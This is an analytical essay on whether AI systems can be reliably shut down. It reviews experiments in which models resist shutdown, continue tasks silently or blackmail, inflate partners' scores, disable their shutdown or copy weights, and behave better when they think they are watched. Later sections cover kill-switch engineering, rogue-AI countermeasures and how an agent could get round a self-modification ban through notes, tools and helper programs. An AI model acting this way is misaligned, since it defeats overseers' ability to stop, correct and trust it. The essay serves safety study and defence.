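A participant in a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated both Palisade's and DeepMind's tests on o4-mini. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, the model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's own 1,000 runs. The difference is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but the behaviour clearly reappeared. With DeepMind's wording, the model did not resist in any of another 100 runs.

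Palisade answered that its firm wording had not eliminated shutdown resistance in every model. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording and agreed that it worked less well than theirs. The two groups also agree more than the headlines suggested, since neither thinks the experiment shows a general drive to survive. According to Live Science, Palisade's preferred explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches some models to put completing tasks above following instructions carefully.

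Some of these instructions still seem clearer than "ambiguous" suggests. A student who had agreed to put down her pen when asked, finished or not, would not think she had a choice between two rules. Grok 4 kept working in two thirds of the runs after an instruction about as clear as that. Ambiguity explains why better wording helps, but an off-switch shouldn't depend on the best wording, which an operator in a hurry may not find.

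In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects to drawing large conclusions from these results. They came from one low-stakes task, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the disobedience after a clear instruction. He reads the results for the other twelve as mild evidence against widespread resistance. That seems fair for 2025 models on maths problems, and it makes tests on other tasks more valuable.

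Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* tested a language model that steered a robot dog around a room on patrol, seeing through its camera. The room had a red button that would shut the dog down at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it took action to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the simulated rate but didn't bring it to zero. The ten trials with the real robot are too few to give a useful rate, since 3 in 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The demonstration mainly shows that the behaviour can occur outside maths quizzes.

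### Sixty-three thousand requests

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, found a way to test many tasks at once. They took recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to respond as though the work were its own. Two sets of recordings came from standard tests of programming and command-line work, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. The third, SWE-chat, came from real developers' sessions with coding agents. With 50 recordings from each set, six kinds of request, ten points of interruption and seven models, they ran

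3 × 50 × 6 × 10 × 7 = 63,000 tests.

The requests included a polite order to stop, news of an emergency elsewhere in the company, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its tokens. A model could stop, ask for a delay, refuse, or first check whether the request carried the operator's digital signature. Continuing the task counted as not complying.

On average, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat, but the rates varied widely. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of Terminal-Bench tests but 0.9% of SWE-bench tests, so a good result on one kind of work doesn't reliably predict the result on another. In the SWE-chat sessions, Qwen disregarded 18.2% of the plainest requests, which only asked it to stop.

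Most models did much worse in earlier runs without the signature check. The team also hid a false order to halt, which the agent should ignore, in files and query results that it would read during a task. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a hidden false order, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
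| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that can't check who sent a stop order may obey a fake one. If the billing agent behaved like Gemini 3.1 Pro, a customer could probably halt it by typing a fake order into an address field. Anthropic's Fable 5 almost never obeyed the fake order, but it also ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones until it could check signatures. The comparison probably overstates how readily the models obey fake orders, because the hidden order used the wording they obeyed most readily in the other tests.

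Suspicion doesn't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures (roughly 180 cases in 21,000 tests) came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. The share was 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. Kimi, for example, confirmed that one request was genuine but still asked for a delay because it had finished a fix and not yet submitted it.

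On Terminal-Bench, the reason models gave most often for not stopping was that the request looked suspicious (39% of failures), followed by the importance of the task (22%). On SWE-bench, models gave no reason in half the failures. Some models treated the order to stop as a deadline. After the warning about tokens, which told it to stop at once, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

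Only a minority of the failures were outright refusals. In the runs without a signature check, the model continued its work without comment in 77% of the failures. A company that searched its logs for refusals would miss most of the failures.

Failure rates also depended on when the request came. DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end, when there was more unsubmitted work to lose. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% near the start to 2.9% near the end, mostly because it questioned the request less often.

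Biyani and colleagues measured only what a model does after it receives a request to stop. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The experiment also blocked any commands the models proposed and gave them no access to a shutdown mechanism. Grok 4.6's 0.4% result therefore does not prove that xAI has fixed the interference with a shutdown mechanism that Palisade measured in Grok 4.

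### Protecting another model

A shutdown order can also concern a different system. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues there and at UC Santa Cruz tested seven models in a fictional company called OpenBrain. One model had to assess another model's work or manage the files that held the other model's weights. If it did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. The instructions did not suggest preventing this.

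All seven models sometimes prevented a partner model's shutdown by inflating scores, disabling the shutdown or saving a copy of the partner's weights elsewhere. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a partner it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro saved a partner's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly acted openly, refusing the task and arguing that its partner deserved an appeal. The models protected even partners they had a history of conflict with, though less often.

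Models also treated their own shutdown differently when they knew of another model. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 31% of those trials, compared with 1% when it was alone.

Song's team found that Gemini 3.1 Pro also often copied weights when it ran inside ordinary commercial agent software. The tools were realistic, but the company, its files and the partner's history were still invented. The finding matters most for companies that have one AI system supervise another, since a supervisor is useless as a safeguard if it withholds reports of failures to prevent a shutdown.

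### Which explanation fits?

There is good evidence that models have a habit of finishing tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro always accepted a shutdown that came after it had finished its work, and the reasons models gave in ShutdownMod often concerned unfinished work. Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that blackmail and similar behaviour in earlier shutdown tests came largely from prompts that stressed how important the goal was. According to Kahn, the rate dropped to nearly zero without that language, which companies almost never use.

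But this habit can't explain why models protected other models. In those tests, finishing the assigned task would have shut the partner model down, and Song says her prompts did not stress any goal.

Self-preservation explains the results less well. In the DeepMind test, Gemini complied every time, even after learning that a newer model would replace it. A model that valued its own survival should also protect itself when it is alone, but Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever did. The best evidence for self-preservation comes from a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model read invented company emails revealing that a manager planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to expose him. Most of the models tested still blackmailed someone when the researchers removed the explicit goal. Anthropic's researchers could not tell how much of this came from a wish to survive,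 bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up.

Some of the behaviour looks like a model playing along with a story or solving a puzzle. In 33% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply at once in the original version of DeepMind's test, its written reasoning included a question about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. The share rose to 89% among the rarer failures after an advance warning. The suspicion was reasonable, because the problems were trivial and the warning was dramatic.

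Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know why models protect one another. The team's paper lists four possible explanations, which are role-play, patterns in the training data, an idea of harm that safety training has made too broad, and a genuine motive to preserve other models. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The overbroad idea of harm seems the simpler guess, at least for Claude Haiku 4.5, which called the shutdown unethical and objected to it openly.

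Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- Vary the amount of unfinished work and keep the wording fixed. A habit of finishing should produce more resistance when more work is at stake.
- Replace the partner with an ordinary program or a human employee facing dismissal. If models protect all of them, solidarity between AI systems is the wrong explanation. Song's team had not yet tried this with people.
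- Give a model its goal through training instead of through a prompt, then tell it that shutdown comes first. If the instruction still works, confusion about priorities is probably the main cause.

The third is the most important for safety, because all of the task-based tests use goals that the experimenters had just typed in. Biyani and colleagues say that a model with a bad goal from training might resist more, and they want to test models deliberately given such goals. Optimists are reassured by how well a plain statement of priorities works, since operators can add one to any prompt. Sceptics reply that such a statement works because it mentions shutdown, and that nobody can list in advance every other harmful shortcut that would help an agent finish its job. Both seem right about their own case, since operators at least know in advance what instruction an off-switch needs.

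### What developers report

Companies publish a system card, a long report on abilities and risks, with each major model. Recent cards give little space to shutdown. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings on respecting restrictions and warnings, deceiving users, contacting other agents and reasoning about graders, but none on accepting shutdown. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews Anthropic's November card under 37 headings, including sandbox escapes and a test of whether the model protects its goals from training, but none is about shutdown.

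Some of these tests are closely related to shutdown, because a model that heeds a warning from its operators is more likely to obey an order to stop. But they don't measure how often a model obeys such an order. The models in ShutdownMod were already a generation behind by December 2026, so there is less public evidence about shutdown for the newest systems than for their predecessors.

### When the model recognises the test

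A model may behave well in an experiment because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about graders or oversight that are not part of the scenario it was given, and reports that such reasoning increased during training. Metagaming isn't harmful in itself, but a model needs it to evade monitoring.

Transformer described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as "remarkably aware of being evaluated". Forkast reported that the testing company Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length.

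The effect on a test result is easy to calculate in the worst case. Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests and always complies in those, while in all other situations it resists at a rate p. The experimenters will then observe

(1 − r) × p.

Suppose a model resists shutdown 10% of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of the tests, testers see it resist in 6% of them. If a later version recognises 90%, they see 1%, although its behaviour in real use is the same. A falling rate of resistance could therefore mean that models are safer or only that they are better at recognising tests. Under the same assumption, an observed rate of 0.3% means a true rate of about 0.5% if the model recognised 41% of the tests, but 30% if it recognised 99%. The 41% figure may be an underestimate, since a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

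Models sometimes behave better when they think someone is watching, though nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra accepts shutdown only when it suspects a test. In Song's experiments, some models graded their partners accurately when they thought people were monitoring them, but inflated the scores when they thought nobody was. In OpenAI's test of a forbidden shortcut, GPT-6 Astra never took the shortcut, while GPT-5.6-Sol took it most of the time. This result is harder to interpret because in about half of the runs Astra's reasoning mentioned how the test would be graded. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a note to the card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

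Recognising a test can also make a model's results look worse. Gemini's suspicion that the shutdown notice was a puzzle probably raised its failure rate in the maths test. Test awareness therefore casts doubt on both alarming and reassuring results, but a company would base a decision to release a model on the reassuring ones.

More realistic tests are one remedy. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark recordings scored 0.95 and 0.98 with the stop request included. The sessions from real developers scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, about the same as the 0.81 for a separate collection of genuine conversations. By this measure the sessions pass as real, but the judges were older models, and a newer one might be better at detecting tests. The jump from 0.43 to 0.79 also suggests that an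 order to stop is itself a strong clue that a session is a test.

Companies could weaken that clue by stopping agents often during ordinary work and recording what happens. A model that receives real shutdown orders every day has less reason to assume the next one is a test. But routine stops would provide little evidence about rare cases in which an agent has a lot to lose, which are hard to simulate convincingly.

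## Can operators stop a system that is already running?

Operators can stop a model that does not respond to requests to stop, at least while it runs on their own machines. The model needs a processor to calculate each token, and whoever controls the processor can halt it. This makes shutdown an engineering problem, and other industries have worked on similar problems for decades.

### Emergency shutdown in a refinery

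The comparison with industrial safety comes from *AI Kill Switches*, which Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji wrote in November 2026 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Refineries and chemical plants have safety instrumented systems, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. A simple one has a sensor, a small controller and a valve. If the pressure in a tank must never exceed 40 bar and the sensor reads 41, the controller closes the valve that feeds the tank, whatever the plant's main computer is doing.

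A plant's emergency shutoff valve has a separate sensor and controller from the ones that run the plant, so a single fault is unlikely to disable both sets. An AI system's off-switch needs the same independence, and so does its monitor, which shouldn't rely on the agent's own reports. The valve also defaults to the safe position. Air pressure holds it open against a spring, so it closes if the air supply fails.

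Engineers test these valves regularly, because a valve that hasn't moved for a year may have stuck without anyone noticing. If hidden faults develop at a rate of λ a year and the engineers test every T years, the average chance that the valve fails when they need it is roughly

λ × T / 2.

With one fault every 50 years (λ = 0.02), yearly tests leave a 1% chance of failure and monthly tests about 0.08%.

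OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop its agent in September 2026, partly because of a hidden fault of this kind. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, so staff had to end it by hand, as Stan reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). Regular drills might have exposed the fault sooner.

The formula assumes that faults appear at random and that nothing exploits them. A capable AI agent might look for faults, so passing a routine test is weaker evidence that its shutdown switch is reliable than it would be for a refinery's. Suspicious behaviour is also much harder to measure than pressure, and an AI system, unlike refinery equipment, might be able to copy itself to another site.

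The safe state is also less obvious for an AI agent than for a refinery, where engineers know which valves to close and where to release the pressure. If the billing company's agent stops halfway through converting a database, half the invoices may be in the old format and half in the new one. Its shutdown procedure should therefore restore the last saved version of the database as well as stop the agent.

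### One account or a whole building

Feldgoise and colleagues sort switches by where they act, from the physical equipment that runs an AI system to the software through which it takes actions. Each level has narrow and broad options. A network operator, for instance, can block one address or cut the links between many. The person who can use a switch may not work for the company that built the AI.

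For the billing company's agent, the levels might look like this. The times are rough estimates, except for OpenAI's, and are measured from when somebody decides to act.

| Level | Example | Who controls it | Time to take effect | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User access | The developer suspends the company's account. | The developer | Seconds to minutes | The company's other uses of the model |
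| Software | The company cancels the agent's passwords and keys. | The company or its software supplier | Seconds to minutes | Other programs that share those keys |
| Model | The server refuses to produce more output for the job. | Whoever runs the model | Up to 35 seconds for OpenAI's research jobs | Little, if the server can single out one job |
| Network | A firewall cuts off the agent's machine. | The company, the data centre or an internet provider | Seconds for one machine, hours for many providers | Other services on the same machine |
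| Chip | The data centre disconnects the four chips, or a keep-alive licence runs out. | The data centre or the licence issuer | Seconds, or whatever is left of the licence | Other jobs on those chips |
| Data centre | Staff cut the power. | The data-centre company | Minutes, if staff are on site | Every customer in the building |

Stopping an agent may take several of these switches. If the server stops running the model, the agent can't plan anything new, but a script it has already started will keep deleting files. If the company cancels the agent's passwords, the model can still do anything that doesn't need one.

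MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch at the model level that the company has built for its own research. The system tracks every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it.

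凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how the monitoring system stops a job by sending its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The server keeps recent permissions in a temporary store, called a cache, so that it doesn't have to ask Control Room every time. This can delay the halt, because a job can keep running on an old permission until the cache updates. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and wants the halt to be immediate.

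If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the server refuses all such requests until Control Room is restored. Like the refinery valve, this default is safe but has a drawback: a fault in the safety system also stops work that has nothing wrong with it. That is easier to accept in research than in a public service. OpenAI runs its public models on a separate, more centralised system with its own emergency procedures, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT.

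At 50 tokens a second, one agent can write 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds, and 10,000 agents can together write 17.5 million. An agent could still send out a stolen password in that time, but 35 seconds is a big improvement on two and a half hours.

Anthropic has concentrated more on detection than on automatic shutdown, according to Axios. To test its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, the company simulated 40 attacks and ran the monitor ten times on each. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. Neither detection nor automatic shutdown is enough alone, because even a fast shutdown switch can't help with an attack that nobody notices.

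### Three emergencies

How effective a shutdown switch is depends mainly on who is running the model. The table compares a criminal who misuses a commercial model, an agent that has reached the internet while its model still runs on the developer's chips, and a harmful open-weight model running on thousands of machines.

| Level | Misused commercial model | Agent that has left its environment | Open-weight model on thousands of machines |
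|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Works until the criminal opens another account | Other services can close accounts the agent has taken over | There is no account to close |
| Software | Works if the criminal depends on the developer's tools | Victims can cancel stolen passwords | Each victim has to protect itself |
| Model | Works | Works | Only the operator of each machine can stop its copy |
| Network | Works until the criminal changes address | Works | Works for machines with known addresses |
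| Chip | Works, but may stop other customers' jobs | Works | Works if the chips already have remote controls |
| Data centre | Works, at a cost to every customer | Works | Works for copies in known data centres |

A criminal customer is the easiest to stop, provided that the developer can tell him apart from its other customers. If it can't, it may have to block everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The US Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic had no way to check nationality on that scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). It therefore suspended both models for all users, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported.

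A developer may have no switch if the customer runs the model on its own network. Anthropic told a court in April 2026 that it had no kill switch for Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to torre.news' *Anthropic issues military AI ‘kill switch’ warning* (2026). NEPIC, a trade body for the process industries in north-east England, points out that a switch on a customer's own equipment needs remote access. The customer can also disable it. Most AI still runs in third-party data centres, where cutting off a user is much simpler.

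#### An agent on the loose

An agent that breaks out onto the internet usually still depends on a model in its developer's data centre. If the developer stops the model, the agent can't act. But it can be hard to identify which job to stop. After the July 2026 breach, OpenAI halted frontier models in every research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each run before letting it resume.

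Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and four other services, so at least five organisations besides OpenAI had breaches to investigate. Any stolen password would still work for anyone else who found it.

An agent is much harder to stop if it has copied its weights to a rented machine, because the developer can't control that copy from its own servers. Feldgoise and colleagues list what responders would then have to find out, including where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them. Responders would also have to check that the measure had worked. Reaching the right engineer at a small foreign cloud company at night could easily take longer than the technical work.

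Delay matters most if the agent keeps copying itself. If every copy could set up another every six hours, one copy would become 16 after a day and 65,536 after four days. A frontier model needs expensive hardware, which would probably slow the copying a great deal, but a smaller model could run on far more machines.

#### Ten thousand copies

Thousands of copies of an open-weight model may exist before anyone discovers a problem. Most will belong to people who are doing nothing wrong. The developer can withdraw the download, but this doesn't affect the copies people already have.

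Removing most copies of a system may not stop it for long. Suppose 10,000 machines are running a harmful version that can spread by itself, and cloud companies and police remove 99% of the copies. If the remaining 100 double every day, there will be 10,000 again in under a week, because a 100-fold increase takes about 6.6 doublings.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice in the most extreme version of this case, where an AI has spread around the world, or is likely to, and threatens a catastrophe for humanity. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, considered three responses: destroying electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue one.

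A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse of up to 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the field tenfold, and nobody can find out how well real data centres would withstand a pulse without setting one off. The strongest part of the pulse also covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so reaching a tenth of it would take

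15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons could cripple the power grids that people would need to fight back, while an AI with shielded machines or backups might recover. Other nuclear powers would probably see the launches as a first strike. Vermeer thinks that when people know where the AI is, it would be better to cut the power to particular data centres or regions.

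The internet is hard to switch off because its designers built it to survive failures. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. Even if all twelve shut down their servers, stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private links would remain.

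An internet shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems. It would contain the AI without removing it, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

Using AI against a rogue AI would do less damage to infrastructure. One proposal is "digital vermin", programs that spread to the same machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another is a "hunter/killer" that finds and deletes copies of the rogue AI. The hunter would have an advantage, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing time. But it would need advanced hacking skills and considerable independence to succeed, which could make it hard to control. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other options, though highly speculative.

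He concludes that none of the existing methods is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should therefore plan together in advance and put most of their effort into prevention. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

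Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligence would be subject to the limits of computation and physics. Every copy has to run on a chip and draw power, which makes it possible in principle to find the copies. But that doesn't help much with a small model running on ten thousand ordinary computers. If the model were being used for fraud, for example, none of Vermeer's drastic measures would be proportionate. People would have to treat it like other malicious software, by blocking machines known to run it and repairing the weaknesses it exploits.

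### Noticing in time

The time a harmful job keeps running is

time to notice + time to decide + time to halt.

In September, detection took about 12 minutes, and deciding to halt the system and doing so took another 150. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes after it came. If the 35-second switch had worked at that point, the total would have been under 16 minutes instead of 162.

In the July breach, by contrast, the models operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece from Rep. Lieu's office. Stopping them two and a half hours sooner would have shortened that time by less than 3%. Better monitoring could have helped much more. Axios reports that OpenAI believes its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

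OpenAI wants severe alerts to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. This would remove the time people take to decide, but it would also shut down harmless jobs after false alarms. If one job in 100,000 is dangerous and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless job in 1,000, about 100 harmless jobs will be stopped for every dangerous one. Researchers can restart a job the next morning, so a company may reasonably accept this rate for research.

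### When other people depend on the system

A system becomes harder to switch off as it becomes more useful, even if the switch works perfectly. A hospital might use a model to plan its operations, while a power company uses the same model to balance supply and demand. A hundred unnecessary shutdowns could then do more harm than the rare dangerous job would. An operator who knows this will hesitate, perhaps for too long.

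*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. A hospital could keep a simpler scheduling program ready and switch to it for an hour every month, which would train the staff and test the changeover. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall), Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, describes a kill switch as a collection of measures that can stop, isolate or safely limit a system, and says companies have to decide in advance how they will use them.

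Few customers seem to have had such a plan in June. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes panic among politicians around the world when Washington's order cut off the models. Countries that react by building their own AI will depend less on systems that another country can shut off, but there will also be more systems and more operators to contact in an emergency.

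### Paying to use your own switch

A company that switches off its AI loses money and may fall behind its competitors. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned" for using a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build.

A rough calculation shows the problem. Say that a shutdown would cost the company $5 million, that the harm would come to $1 billion if the alarm is real, and that the company would have to pay for a tenth of the harm. The company saves money by shutting down only if the chance of a real emergency is above

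5 / 100 = 5%.

For society as a whole, a shutdown is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 5 / 1,000, or 0.5%. When the chance is between 0.5% and the company's higher threshold, the company has a financial reason to leave the system running even though stopping it would be better for everyone else. Making the company pay for more of the harm would bring the two thresholds closer together.

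AI companies paused some of their own systems in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, and later restored limited access with closer monitoring. According to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised actions online.

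Stopping one model can also be less disruptive than it seems. When OpenAI moved its Astra models to more secure environments in August, the computing power they used fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models used 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the fall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. By those figures, total use fell by only about 2%. Caution doesn't always lower a company's share price either. Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed its next model, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

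These examples are encouraging, but they involve research and unreleased models. Switching off a product that millions of customers pay for would be a much harder test, and the June shutdown happened only because the government ordered it. A company could reduce the temptation to wait by deciding beforehand which alerts will stop a system and requiring staff to justify keeping it on. OpenAI does this with its 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts, which makes pausing the default.

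### Would unplugging a cable have been enough?

Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and could have been enough for the incidents so far. This is a good answer to the claim that AI is already impossible to switch off. In both July and September, OpenAI could stop its models by refusing to run them, and nobody needed to shut down the internet.

But a local switch has to work and somebody has to use it in time, and in September neither happened. A better switch and regular drills can fix that, though they can't do much once the model's weights are on someone else's computer. Operators can therefore rely on local switches only to the extent that the weights are protected.

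## Can self-modification be restricted to safe changes?

A company can guard an agent's weights perfectly and still find, a month later, that it is running a different system. Suppose the billing company forbids its agent to change its own weights or edit the software that runs it, and makes both sets of files read-only. The agent can still change in several ways:

| What changes | Example | Does the ban cover it? |
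|---|---|---|
| Weights | The agent trains itself on its own past sessions. | Yes |
| Code | It removes the step that asks a person to approve an edit. | Yes |
| Stored notes | It writes "skip the slow tests" and reads this every morning. | No |
| Tools | It writes a script that edits and publishes in one go, with no pause for approval. | No |
| A subordinate program | It leaves a small program running overnight that fixes bugs by its own rules. | No |
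| A successor | It prepares the training data for next year's agent. | No |

By the end of the month, the agent skips tests, publishes without approval and has a helper working overnight, although the protected files are unchanged.

Omohundro proposed limiting self-improvement "to specified types". Banning every change that affects later behaviour would be too strict, since it would stop a system from learning a customer's new address. A list of permitted changes is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it also excludes changes its writers didn't think of. The billing company might permit the short daily notes described earlier and tools that an employee has reviewed.

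### Limits that pass to helpers

Omohundro's list extends the limits to any computation the agent starts, so that a helper program can't break them on the agent's behalf. This rule has to apply to the helpers too. Suppose agent A may start only programs that obey the four limits. If A starts B, which obeys them, and B starts C, which doesn't, A has still kept its rule. To prevent this, the company can call a program compliant only if it obeys the four limits and starts only compliant programs. C can then appear only if B breaks the rule, and the same holds however long the chain gets.

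Operating systems already do part of this, because a program normally passes its permissions and resource limits on to the programs it starts. But this works only on machines the company controls, so it doesn't cover a job the agent asks an outside service to run, or a script it sends to a colleague to run at home. Restricting a successor is harder still, because somebody has to establish in advance that a new and possibly more intelligent system will follow the rules.

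### Proof before every rewrite

The most demanding answer is to allow a change only after a proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical design that may rewrite any part of its own software on that condition. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also has a set of axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function u. The searcher generates candidate rewrites and looks for a proof that

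u(rewrite now) > u(leave the code alone and keep searching).

The machine carries out a rewrite when it finds a proof that doing so is better than continuing to search. The value of continuing includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later, so the machine doesn't accept the first small gain if waiting would be provably better. Each rewrite is the best available choice relative to the machine's axioms.

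Some of these proofs are easy. If a new version of a subroutine gives the same answers in half the time, and switching takes a second, the switch is worthwhile for any long-running system. Most useful changes are harder to prove worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an extra tool for a coding agent, which may help or confuse it depending on the model and the task. To prove that the billing agent would benefit from a new search tool, the searcher would need a formal account of how billions of weights respond to the tool and of what customers will ask for next year. Making machine-written proofs easier to produce helps with changes like the faster subroutine, but it doesn't supply the axioms missing for changes like the search tool.

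Schmidhuber acknowledged that even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine has to ignore improvements whose value it can't prove, because any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

The theorem also concerns usefulness rather than safety. A Gödel machine may delete its proof searcher if that raises u, and Schmidhuber mentions one that spends ten years building itself faster hardware from the resources around it. The machine may change u itself only if the change is better as measured by the old u. To restrict it to safe changes, its designers would also have to require every new version to obey the four limits, and write those limits in terms the axioms cover.

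### Why no automatic gate is perfect

Perhaps some cleverer test could approve every real improvement and reject everything else. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no computer program can do this for all possible updates. Call the program that approves updates the gate. Their argument uses an update q that contains a copy of the gate:

1. q runs the gate on q itself.
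2. If the gate approves q, q behaves badly.
3. If the gate rejects q, q behaves well.

Whatever the gate decides about q is wrong. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help if it must be right at least two thirds of the time on every update. Keeping its code secret makes q harder to construct, but q still exists.

Either half of the guarantee is easy to get alone. For example, a gate that rejects every change never approves a bad one. A more useful gate requires a valid proof that a change is an improvement. If the axioms are true, this gate approves no bad changes, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many good ones. For a safety limit, rejecting good changes is better than approving bad ones, though a company whose competitors use a looser gate may disagree. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, so human judgement might do better, but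 the theorem doesn't show that it does.

### Can a system vouch for its successor?

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes a difficulty that arises when the update is itself a system that will make decisions by proof. Let T be a system of axioms and rules of logic. Agent A acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. A is deciding whether to build B, a faster agent that follows the same rule.

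A can't check B's actions one by one beforehand, because if it could predict them all, it would hardly need B. It has to argue in general terms: B will do only what T proves safe, and whatever T proves safe is safe, so B is safe. The middle step requires A to prove in T, for every sentence S about safety,

if T proves S, then S is true.

That looks harmless, but Löb's theorem rules it out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts the result informally: a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove that statement. The reasoning goes like this:

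1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S" for some sentence S.
2. Construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then S". Gödel's methods make such self-reference possible.
3. Imagine that T proves L. T can then also prove that it has proved L, since checking a proof is mechanical. Together these give a proof of S. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
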